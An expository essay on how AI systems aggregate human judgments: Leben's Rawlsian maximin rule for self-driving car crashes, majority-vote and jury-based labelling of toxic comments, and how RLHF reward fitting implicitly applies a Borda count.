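In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged what a car should do in a crash. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, proposed a rule that needs no survey. The car applies maximin to each person's estimated chance of survival, choosing the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. A victim's job or popularity makes no difference, so no majority can have a homeless pedestrian sacrificed for an executive. Leben derived the rule from Rawls's veil of ignorance, which Rawls designed for choosing the principles of a whole society.

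### What Rawls's argument was for

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would agree on if they had to live together as free equals. In a real negotiation, the rich would press for low taxes, and members of the largest religion would press for privileges for their faith. Rawls therefore imagined an "original position" in which a veil of ignorance hides whatever could bias the negotiators. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* lists what they do not know, including their own and everyone else's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities and psychological dispositions. They do know general facts about human life, such as that people need food and often work harder for a reward.

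People who do not know their own goals cannot bargain for them, but they can still want what Rawls called primary goods, which are useful for almost any goal: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. He argued that the negotiators would distribute these goods by two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reproduces. The first gives everyone an equal right to the same basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if the better positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". This last condition, the difference principle, allows surgeons to earn more than cleaners if the higher pay leaves the poorest better off than equal pay would.

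Rawls's first principle, which protects basic liberties, takes priority over the second. A government may not ban a minority's religion to raise the incomes of the poorest, however much they would gain. Both principles apply to the basic structure of society, the main institutions that settle people's rights and prospects. Scholars disagree about whether private companies belong to it. In *Derek Leben on Ethics for Robots and Artificial Intelligences*, Leben acknowledged to Carroll that Rawls was mainly designing policies and institutions, and said that he wanted to judge individual actions in the same way. Leben's crash rule keeps Rawls's concern for the worst-off but has no counterpart to the first principle.

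Rawls thought maximin was sensible only when people cannot estimate probabilities, care little about gaining more than the minimum it secures, and might otherwise face an intolerable outcome. He believed that choosing a society's principles came close to meeting these conditions, because equal liberties and a decent income are a minimum that people could live with.

### How the car decides

The algorithm needs to know who is at risk, what the car can do, and each person's probability of survival under each action. It then takes these steps:

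1. For each action, find the lowest survival probability.
2. Choose the action for which that lowest probability is highest.
3. If actions tie, ignore ("mask") the tied values and repeat the first two steps with the rest.
4. If no values remain to separate the actions, choose at random.

*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post by the philosopher John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes four pedestrians who stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes, it will still hit them, and if it swerves, it will hit a wall. The first two rows of the table use Danaher's invented probabilities, and the last two swap the pedestrians' and the passenger's chances of surviving a collision.

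| Action | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |
| Brake, after the swap | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| Swerve, after the swap | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 4.01 |

In the original example, maximin makes the car brake because the lowest survival chance for anyone is 0.05 if it brakes and 0.01 if it swerves. On average, about 1.2 of the five people survive, compared with about 4 if it swerved. After the swap, the car swerves, although the expected numbers of survivors have hardly changed. The "worst-off person" is whoever would be in the greatest danger, so the rule does not protect any particular social group. It favors the one person in the original example and the other four after the swap.

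In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) changed how the algorithm handles ties. Suppose the passenger and the pedestrians would all have a 0.01 chance of surviving a collision. The 2017 version masks every 0.01 at once, which leaves one person at 0.99 if the car brakes and four people at 0.99 if it swerves. The algorithm treats this as another tie and ends up choosing at random. Leben rejected this procedure because it can rank two options equally even when one is better for somebody and worse for nobody. For example, if three people would get 1, 2 and 2 under one option and 1, 1 and 2 under another, masking all the 1s leaves only 2s on both sides.

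The revised rule, called leximin, sets aside one tied value at a time. Braking then still leaves a pedestrian with a 0.01 chance of survival, while swerving leaves nobody below 0.99, so the car swerves and saves the four. But the number of people counts only in an exact tie. If the pedestrians' chance of survival rises from 0.01 to 0.011, the car hits all four of them. A car probably could not estimate anyone's chances that precisely.

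### Caution, numbers and helmets

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known criticism of maximin in 1975. He imagined someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst possible result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying in New York, however safe the flight. The continuity axiom of standard decision theory rules out such extreme caution. If someone prefers Chicago to New York, and New York to death, there must be some risk of a crash small enough for them to accept.

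Leben's car is less cautious than this because it compares people's chances of survival, not just whether they could die. It would accept a tiny risk to one person to spare another a large one. But it becomes extremely cautious again when people's chances are close together, because it will not lower the lowest chance of survival from 0.05 to 0.049, however much the others would benefit.

Harsanyi also argued that self-interested people behind the veil would choose whatever gives the best result on average, since they could turn out to be anyone. In Danaher's example, someone equally likely to be any of the five people has a 79% chance of survival if the car swerves (3.97 divided by 5) and a 24% chance if it brakes. Leben accepts that a self-interested person should reason this way when the odds are known, but replies that a "thick" veil also hides how many people are in each position. If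 the negotiators knew that one person in fifty was paralysed, they might gamble on the 2% risk and neglect that person's needs. The thick veil appeals to small minorities because negotiators who don't know the odds cannot discount a group's interests for being small.

This reply is less convincing for a crash than for a constitution. The car has already counted the people at risk, so a designer must decide to make it ignore that count. Two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin are also missing, because the car estimates probabilities and the minimum that maximin secures is a 5% chance of living, which nobody would find satisfactory. A chance of survival also may not be a primary good in the way that survival is. It seems more like a gamble for a primary good, and people normally compare gambles by their odds.

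Leben also defends leximin without relying on the veil. In his view, morality evolved to make self-interested creatures cooperate, so the best moral rule is the one that does this most reliably. He compares moral rules in simple games and finds that maximising the total can fail, because it may require most players to lose so that one can gain enormously. He argues that leximin produces cooperation in every such game. But in all these games, some outcome is better for everyone than the result of selfish play. No such outcome exists when a car must endanger either its passenger or four pedestrians, so a rule's success in the games is weak evidence that it is right for the crash.

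The number of lives lost is still the hardest result to accept. With forty pedestrians instead of four, the car would still brake, and about 3 people would survive on average instead of nearly 40. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that the verdict seems less strange to people who really do not know which person they will be, and that every rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The first reply again depends on people not knowing the numbers, since anyone who knew them would prefer a 79% chance to a 24% chance. The second reply could be used to defend almost any rule.

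Maximin also disadvantages people who take precautions. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, it hits the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Leben dismisses some critics' worry that riders would stop wearing helmets. He is surely right that such dilemmas are so rare that a helmet is far more likely to save its wearer than to get them hit. He answers the charge of unfairness by saying that the car does not target or punish anyone, since its aim is only to raise the lowest chance of survival. But the careful rider is still hit because the other was careless. A car that minimised expected deaths would hit the same rider, so this unfairness is no reason to prefer that rule to maximin.

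### Who counts as badly off

Somebody has to define "worst off" before a car can protect the worst-off person. Leben defines it by the probability of survival but considers weighting that probability by quality-adjusted life years, which health economists use to measure the years a person has left, reduced for ill health. He is wary of this weighting, partly because he expects public outrage.

Suppose the car must hit either a younger person with 30 years left to live or an older person with 5. The person it hits has a 0.05 chance of survival, and the other has a 0.99 chance. Multiplying chances by years gives a lowest score of 0.25 if the car hits the older person (0.05 × 5) and 1.5 if it hits the younger one (0.05 × 30). Maximin picks the option with the higher minimum, so the car hits the younger person, although people usually propose counting years in order to favour the young. If the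 car instead minimises the largest loss, it hits the older person, because the younger one would lose about 28 expected years and the older one about 5. Leben argues elsewhere in the book for measuring changes in people's condition, which would favour the younger person here.

The instruction to protect the worst-off does not determine which measure is right. A designer has to choose one, and younger and older pedestrians have opposite interests in that choice. Leben's procedure calculates what a self-interested person would accept in the original position and treats this as everyone's agreement, so nobody affected can propose another measure or block the one chosen.

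Leben leaves the public out because he regards moral problems as engineering problems, like building a bridge, whose solutions do not depend on culture. He also objects that the Moral Machine collected people's prejudices by asking about class and occupation. A minority might well be safer with a good calculation than with a prejudiced vote. But even if engineers know best how to build a bridge, that doesn't mean they alone should decide where it goes and whom it serves.

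The physicist Sean Carroll raised a related difficulty in his interview with Leben. Religious people may have deep convictions about right and wrong that they would have to set aside behind the veil, so the agreement reached there could contradict what they believe. Leben conceded this, but answered that people who live together cannot have all their beliefs respected, and that a moral theory has to rest on values everyone shares. That is reasonable, but in his method the theorist decides what those values are.

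### Public reasons and mixed principles

In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) draw on Rawls's later work to argue that a government should not justify its rules for self-driving cars by utilitarianism or any other single doctrine. Reasonable people in a free society hold incompatible religious and moral views, and the rules affect the basic rights of all of them. Brändle and Schmidt also set aside the original position, because the citizens of a particular society may not accept it.

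They start instead from commitments that all reasonable citizens share. Likely examples are a right to mobility and the view that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others. These commitments can conflict, so the next step is to adjust them until they fit together as plausibly as possible. Any of them can be revised. A rule for cars is justified if it belongs to the resulting system.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich treats the cars' behaviour primarily as a political problem that calls for compromise, while another philosopher, Geoff Keeling, objects that a society could collectively settle on an immoral rule. Brändle and Schmidt take a position between the two, seeking a moral justification that uses only shared premises. Officials would then have to defend a rule to a minority with reasons its members already accept, which Leben's calculation does not require. This would not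 give the minority a vote or a veto. Brändle and Schmidt acknowledge that researchers could be mistaken about what all reasonable citizens believe, and they call for empirical research to reduce that risk.

Most driving involves no choice between deaths, but a car passing between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk between its passenger and the cyclist if it moves slightly to either side. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a dissertation that Leben helped examine, describes a planner for such situations. The planner estimates the probability and harm of a collision for each possible path. It then scores the path by combining maximin with three other principles, which concern total risk, inequality of risk, and responsibility for risk.

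A simplified example that leaves out responsibility shows how the combination works. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 5 and the passenger's is 1 if the car stays close to the cyclist, and both risks are 4 if it moves away. Staying close gives the lower total (6 against 8), but moving away gives the lower maximum (4 against 5) and the smaller difference between their risks (0 against 4). If these three scores count equally, moving away has the better combined score, 12 against 15 (lower is better). If the total counts three times as much as each of the others, staying close has the better score, 27 against 28.

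Maximin is then only one of several considerations, which softens the sudden reversals in Danaher's example but makes the outcome depend heavily on the weights. Geisslinger set the weights using an experiment that measured participants' preferences among the principles, and tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The experiment let some people influence how the car distributes risk. It also brought back the problem of how to combine their answers, and raised the question of whether the participants resemble the cyclists and pedestrians who will bear the risk.

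### What people choose behind a veil

Leben calculates what people would choose behind the veil, while Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) simulated the veil in experiments for *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Some members had fields full of trees, and others had very few.

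The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping members who already had good fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged. People in the comparison group learned which field was theirs before choosing, while people behind the veil learned it afterwards.

The table shows how much greater the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were behind the veil. (Odds of 3 to 1, for example, mean a 75% chance.)

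| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds behind the veil, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic task | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with a figure to control | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear difference |

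The first result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies give a better idea of the effect. In the fifth, participants could still see charts of how each principle distributed the trees, but without a description that mentioned the "most disadvantaged", the veil had no clear effect on their choices. Whoever words the options can therefore influence what people choose, which is a risk if the method is used to set policy.

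Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants why they had chosen as they did. Among people behind the veil in the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in their choices, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. If fairness was the motive, the result supports helping the worst-off but undermines Leben's argument for doing so, which relies on self-interest. But the percentages overstate the evidence for that motive, because people gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who had just helped the disadvantaged would naturally call it fair.

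After the harvest, the researchers assigned each person a new field and asked them to choose again. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited, would now lose under that principle. In the second study, 66% of these people stood by the principle if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30% in the comparison group. The veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now lose under that principle. Among them, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the comparison group stood by their choice. But the second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by standing by a principle.

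All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and they could choose between only two principles, although some earlier experiments had found support for a compromise that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. The researchers told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that they would like to see whether the results replicate in other regions and cultures, and with other uses of AI. They also said that the larger question of how to choose values through fair and inclusive processes was still open.

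### Consent that nobody gave

In these experiments, one member of each group chose a principle for all four. In Leben's method, no real person chooses. The people affected do not consent in either case. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls in the 1970s, arguing that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. For example, someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning that it was valuable, has no duty to sell it at that price on Tuesday.

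A hypothetical choice can still expose a biased rule. *Unit 5*, a textbook chapter on justice, agrees with critics that the veil on its own ignores too much of real life, but defends it as a way to correct for people's own interests and values. If nobody would accept a rule that sacrifices homeless pedestrians without first knowing that they themselves had a home, that is a strong argument against the rule, even if no one has asked a homeless person. But the imagined negotiators have forgotten their own experiences, so they can't supply what real people know. A wheelchair user, for example, might have noticed that cars misjudge how wheelchairs move, and could say so at a public hearing.

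Leben gives real consent priority when there is time to ask for it. He says that if a care robot finds gangrene in a patient's feet and she clearly refuses treatment, it must do nothing, even though she may die. He exempts cars because they will almost never have time to consult anyone before a collision. But engineers write the rule long before the crash, and regulators could publish it and hold hearings in the meantime.

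The greater obstacle is that passengers and pedestrians may give incompatible answers, and a rule that needed everyone's consent might never pass. The decision then returns to voting or bargaining, where a small group can lose again. One way to combine the two approaches would be to use the veil of ignorance only to exclude rules, much as Germany's guidelines exclude choosing victims by age or other personal features. The people who share the roads with these cars would then debate and vote on the remaining rules.

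## Deciding by majority which comments count as toxic

Automated moderation affects anyone who reads or writes comments online. Platforms use classifiers, programs that sort comments into categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic", to hide comments or send them to a moderator. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and a few people usually vote on each label.

### Five ratings and one label

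A developer typically asks several annotators whether each comment is toxic. If three of five say no, the developer records "not toxic" as the correct label and discards the other two answers. A classifier that agrees with the two dissenters is then counted as wrong. Developers pool people's comparisons of chatbot answers in much the same way. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that this treats disagreement as noise.

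Majority voting works well when disagreement comes from mistakes. Suppose annotators must decide whether "java" in a sentence means coffee or the programming language, and each independently gets it right 80% of the time. A majority of five will then be right 94% of the time. Condorcet made this argument in 1785, but it holds only if there is a correct answer and each voter is more likely than not to find it.

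Annotators disagree about toxicity for several reasons. An annotator may click the wrong button or not know enough about the speaker. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, cite research in which annotators were less likely to call text in African American English offensive if they knew it was in that dialect. Two people can also understand a comment the same way but disagree about whether it is acceptable, because their values differ or only one of them has been the target of such remarks. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) attributes disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and finds it even in tasks that seem objective.

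Suppose a comment insults a group that makes up one in ten annotators. 80% of the annotators in that group call the comment toxic, and so do 20% of the others. A randomly drawn annotator then says "toxic" with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. If five annotators are drawn independently, the chance that at least three say "toxic" is about 11%. If three of the five come from the targeted group, that chance is about 65%.

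| Members of the targeted group among the five | Chance that the majority says "toxic" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 5 | 94% |

A random panel has no member of the group 59% of the time. Hiring more annotators puts the group at a greater disadvantage, because a larger random panel reflects the overall majority more reliably. With 25 annotators, the chance of a "toxic" label falls to about 0.5%. Whether or not the group is right about the comment, the label depends on who is on the panel, so a developer who recruits whoever is available has influenced the outcome, perhaps without noticing.

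Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. If a platform hid every comment that at least one of five random annotators called toxic, it would hide this one 78% of the time, but it would also hide 67% of the comments that 20% of people in every group find toxic. The developer could instead use a soft label, recording that 26% of annotators found the comment toxic rather than storing a single verdict. Bachmann and colleagues describe soft labels as a way to preserve legitimate disagreement. But the 26% figure does not show that four in five of the people the comment insults find it toxic, and the platform still has to decide whether to hide it.

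### What a high accuracy score hides

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured how many individual opinions a classifier contradicts. To separate slips from settled opinions, they used cases where the same person had labelled the same comment twice. If each answer has a probability p of being a slip, a person's two answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). On comments that split annotators about 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 18%. Correcting for slips of this size changes a 60–40 split to about 65–35, so some of the disagreement was noise, but most of it remained.

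The researchers applied this correction to 1.8 million comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, each rated by four to ten people. They imagined a classifier that always predicts the majority label, which would get a perfect score on a standard test. When it flagged a comment as toxic, people's settled opinions matched its label 77.4% of the time. But it flagged the comment in only 49.4% of the cases in which someone's settled opinion was that a comment was toxic.

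Developers often report a measure called ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers had reached 0.95 on the Jigsaw comments, which made the task look nearly solved. But even the imaginary perfect classifier scored only 0.73 when judged against individual opinions.

On four other tasks, Gordon and colleagues estimated how often a perfect majority-predictor would match an individual's settled answer:

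| Task | Match with individual opinions |
|---|---|
| Which meaning a word has in a sentence | 99.7% |
| What object an image shows | 91.1% |
| How adult a web page's content is | 79.5% |
| How credible an article is | 62.6% |

These results support majority labels for word meanings and, to a lesser extent, for images. A question with a low figure can still have a correct answer, however. The last row comes from 26 crowd workers who rated 50 articles, and some of them may have misjudged the evidence. If so, the remedy is expertise, and giving a minority more seats would help only if its members knew more about the subject.

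A clearer definition of toxicity would remove some misunderstandings, but Gordon and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which giving annotators a definition did little to improve their agreement. They also cite research on the expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum, who disagreed with one another about 29% of removed posts.

### Whose attitudes the labels carry

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) investigated who disagrees about what is toxic, and why. In one study, 641 Americans answered questions about their beliefs and rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were racist towards Black people, five were in African American English, and five merely contained swearing.

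Beliefs predicted the ratings better than race did. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the racist posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), while people who thought hate speech was harmful found them more offensive (0.45). Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.59 for white participants. The two groups did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

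In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants judged each post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. A majority can therefore harm a minority both by leaving up attacks on its members and by hiding what they write in their own dialect. A platform that tries to reduce those attacks by hiding more comments of every kind may also hide more of what the minority writes in its dialect.

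Sap and colleagues also examined Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On the racist posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those given by people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers called the comparison a pilot study. A less troubling possibility is that people with low scores rated nearly every post as very racist, so their ratings varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

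Race had a weak effect in these studies, which suggests that recruiting annotators by race alone may not bring in different views. But 15 hand-picked posts are not enough to estimate how often groups disagree across a whole platform, and differences were larger in other data.

### Predicting what the targeted group would say

Fleisig and colleagues argued that the people a comment targets are well placed to judge it, because they are the most affected and usually have the most relevant experience. Being affected gives people a claim to be heard even if they know no more than anyone else. But it does not give the targeted group sole authority, because someone whose comment is hidden is also affected. Experience is a reason to listen to any well-informed person, including those the comment does not target.

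The system had two parts, built on language models of the time. One identified the group that a comment targeted. The other predicted how a particular annotator would rate the comment from 0 to 4, based on the annotator's demographic details and answers to a short survey about online life. The two parts were used together to estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the comment. The data came from 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people.

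The researchers compared this system with one that predicted a single average rating for each comment. The average error in predicting the targeted group's rating fell 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59, and the error for individual members of the group fell from 0.89 to 0.73. The system was also 28% better at predicting how much members of the group disagreed, which an average rating can hide.

The survey answers helped as much as demographic details. Across all annotators, the error was 0.88 when the model had only the text, and adding the annotator's race did not reduce it. The error fell to 0.79 with either a full set of demographic details or the survey answers alone, and to 0.69 with both. This fits the finding of Sap and colleagues that attitudes explain much of the disagreement.

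But the system was not equally accurate for all minorities. Its errors were among the smallest for non-binary annotators (below 0.66) and among the largest for transgender annotators (above 1.24). It also had trouble identifying which groups a comment targeted. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, its list of targeted groups was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. They recommended using the system to find comments on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, and then asking human moderators or members of that group to decide.

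### A jury of predicted votes

A year earlier, in *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used the same comments to build a system in which a moderator decides whose judgments count. The 17,280 annotators disagreed about whether a comment was toxic 35.9% of the time. The system predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the groups the annotator belongs to, and the annotator's past ratings.

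The moderator then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men, three of the twelve Black. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. If the result is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"), the comment counts as toxic.

The final step averages the jurors' ratings instead of taking a majority vote, so a third of the jury can prevail if its members give a comment high enough ratings. For example, if four jurors rate a comment 3 and the other eight rate it 0, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic.

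The jury can also change with the subject. A platform might keep six permanent seats and give the other six to women when a post is about sexual harassment, or to Black jurors when it is about racism. Moderators can ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, to see how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

Gordon and colleagues compared the system with a conventional classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The conventional classifier's average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.90 overall, 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for white annotators. One would expect this gap if Black annotators were outvoted more often. The new system reduced the error to 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.60 for white annotators.

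The researchers then recruited 18 moderators from online communities, mainly on Discord and Reddit, and analysed the juries that 16 of them designed. The share of non-white people was 2.9 times as high on these juries as among the original annotators, who were 74% white, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the conventional classifier's on 13.6% of comments. These comments were more divisive, with pairs of annotators disagreeing about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

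The 13.6% measures how many verdicts changed, not whether the new verdicts were better. Some verdicts would probably have changed even if the moderators had kept the original mix of annotators, because the jury system also predicted ratings more accurately than the conventional classifier. When both predicted the average rating of the same ten annotators, the classifier was off by 0.41 and the jury system by 0.27.

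### Who picks the jurors, and whom they speak for

A moderator still has to choose the jury, and one who picks prejudiced jurors will get prejudiced verdicts. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that platforms publish the makeup of their juries. Outsiders could then try other makeups and object to the one in use, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side removes a juror for an improper reason. Fleisig and colleagues add that a moderator may not recognise whom a comment targets, or may choose jurors who confirm the moderator's own view.

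Publishing the jury improves on majority labels, which involve a similar choice that nobody sees. But it gives a minority little power unless someone can make the platform change the jury. Otherwise, a company could blame an unpopular decision on jurors it selected itself, a risk that Gordon and colleagues call abdication of responsibility.

A few annotators also probably cannot represent a whole group. In the five-rater example, guaranteeing the targeted group one seat raises the chance of a "toxic" label only to 15%. There is also a 20% chance that this person finds the comment acceptable, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the group does not mind it. Gordon and colleagues tested a version of their system that used annotators' group memberships but did not distinguish between individuals. Its average error was 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the full version, so people with the same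 group labels still differed considerably in their judgments.

Larger panels reduce this problem, but the smallest groups have too few annotators to fill them. The test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men, for example. The researchers also had to drop about 4% of the juror descriptions that moderators requested, because too few annotators matched them. People who belong to several minorities are therefore the most likely to be left out of the jury.

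Giving the targeted group more seats does not settle disagreements within it. In the example, one in five of its members did not find the comment toxic. Some of them may use the same words among friends, as people do with slurs their group has reclaimed. If the group's majority always decides, these members could become a persistent minority within it.

One response is to group annotators by how often they agree rather than by demographics. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trains models on such clusters. This predicted labels better than training on majority votes or building a separate model for each annotator, and it took less computation than the separate models did. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) had already shown that a model that keeps annotators' judgments separate during training could match or beat standard methods on seven subjective tasks. But the clustering method still combines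 its predictions into one label at the end, so a small cluster can be outvoted at that stage.

These juries also give annotators very little voice. Most annotators rated about 20 comments, and a model then predicts their votes on new comments they will never hear about. Unlike real jurors, the predicted jurors cannot hear arguments or change one another's minds. A minority may get better outcomes from such a system, but its members cannot argue for a different rule or block a bad one.

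### Language models in place of annotators

Developers can replace human annotators with large language models, which are much cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared the two for detecting hate speech on TikTok. With 3,800 labels each, classifiers trained on one language model's labels matched or slightly outperformed those trained on human labels. With 24,774 of the model's labels, which cost a tenth as much as the human ones, three of the four classifiers tested did better than their human-trained versions. However, these scores compare each prediction with a single stored label, so they cannot show whose opinions the labels left out.

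*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that language models agreed with one another more than people did on harmful posts about American elections, and it presents majority voting among models as a way to make labels more robust. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that on contested subjects such as hate speech, this higher agreement can hide valuable human disagreement. Condorcet's argument for majorities also assumes that voters make independent errors. Five models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right.

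A model can instead estimate what share of a group would object to a comment. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Fallback to Frontline* on 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the targeted group. They found that one estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own answers.

Matching the accuracy of four group members' averaged answers is a lower bar than it may seem. Suppose 80% of a group finds a comment toxic. Estimating that share from one member's yes-or-no answer gives either 100% or 0%, with an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Averaging four members' answers reduces this to 0.04. A model that estimated 60% would have the same squared error, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, even though it was wrong by 20 percentage points. Asking more members would reduce the error further, but asking the same model again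 would help little because it would give almost the same answer.

The estimates were also less accurate for the groups that majority labels are most likely to overlook. In a second dataset, errors grew as groups became more specific and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were better than most of the models at estimating how non-binary people's ratings of particular comments differed from men's. Asking models to reason before answering could make their estimates worse, because they tended to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting the group's ratings.

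Amin and colleagues recommend combining models' estimates with regular checks by people. They also accept that when the stakes are high, letting the people affected judge for themselves may be more important than having the most accurate estimate of their average opinion.

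## Chatbots trained on pooled human ratings

Chatbot developers also combine many people's judgments, but they use a statistical formula, which is harder to recognize as a vote than a platform's majority labeling of comments. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), such formulas implicitly apply particular voting rules even when designers intend to stay neutral.

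### From comparisons to a chatbot

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model is trained on their choices to give each answer a score, called its reward. The chatbot is then trained to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

To fit the reward model, developers normally use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, and look for the rewards that best explain the raters' picks. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then:

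probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The formula suits a single judge who is sometimes inconsistent. If 60% of the picks favour A over B, the best fit gives A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's. That gap could come from one person who wavers, or from sixty people who firmly want A and forty who firmly want B. The reward model is fitted without information about who made each comparison, so it cannot distinguish these cases. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the term "mythical user" for the imaginary person whose tastes best explain everyone's picks. Because one set of rewards has to represent all the raters, the fitting procedure acts as the aggregation rule and determines whose disagreements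 the rewards reflect.

### A Borda count that nobody chose

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with hidden context, the fitted rewards rank answers exactly as the Borda count does. Hidden context is anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity or income. An answer's Borda score here is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

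When the model fits the ratings as well as it can, the average win rate it predicts for each answer equals that answer's average win rate in the ratings. Answers with higher rewards have higher predicted averages, so the answer with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a.

| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average |
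|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer b gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer a to b. The fitted model predicts that only 42% would prefer a, because no set of three rewards can reproduce all three win rates. The minority gets its first choice, while the majority gets its second. But if the developer removes c, which nobody ranks first, a beats b by 60 to 40.

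With a 70% majority and a 30% minority, a averages 70% and b only 65%, so a wins and the minority gets its last choice. With these three answers, a minority with these preferences loses only when it makes up less than one third of raters. The result also depends on which answers are compared. If the developer adds a near copy of c, b's average rises to 77% and b wins again.

How often raters see each pair also matters. With a 60% to 40% split, a gets the highest reward if raters compare b with c less than a third as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The rule is therefore simple majority only when there are just two answers. Any protection it gives a minority depends on the minority's size and on which answers the developer shows raters, who cannot propose others. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that changing the weights in the fit can remove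 the sensitivity to near copies.

As in any Borda count, raters can also gain by lying. With 100 raters split 60 to 40, *a* would win if 21 of the majority falsely ranked *c* above *b*, so a coordinated majority could remove the advantage the rule gives the minority.

The picks also don't record how much each rater has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Low-income students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

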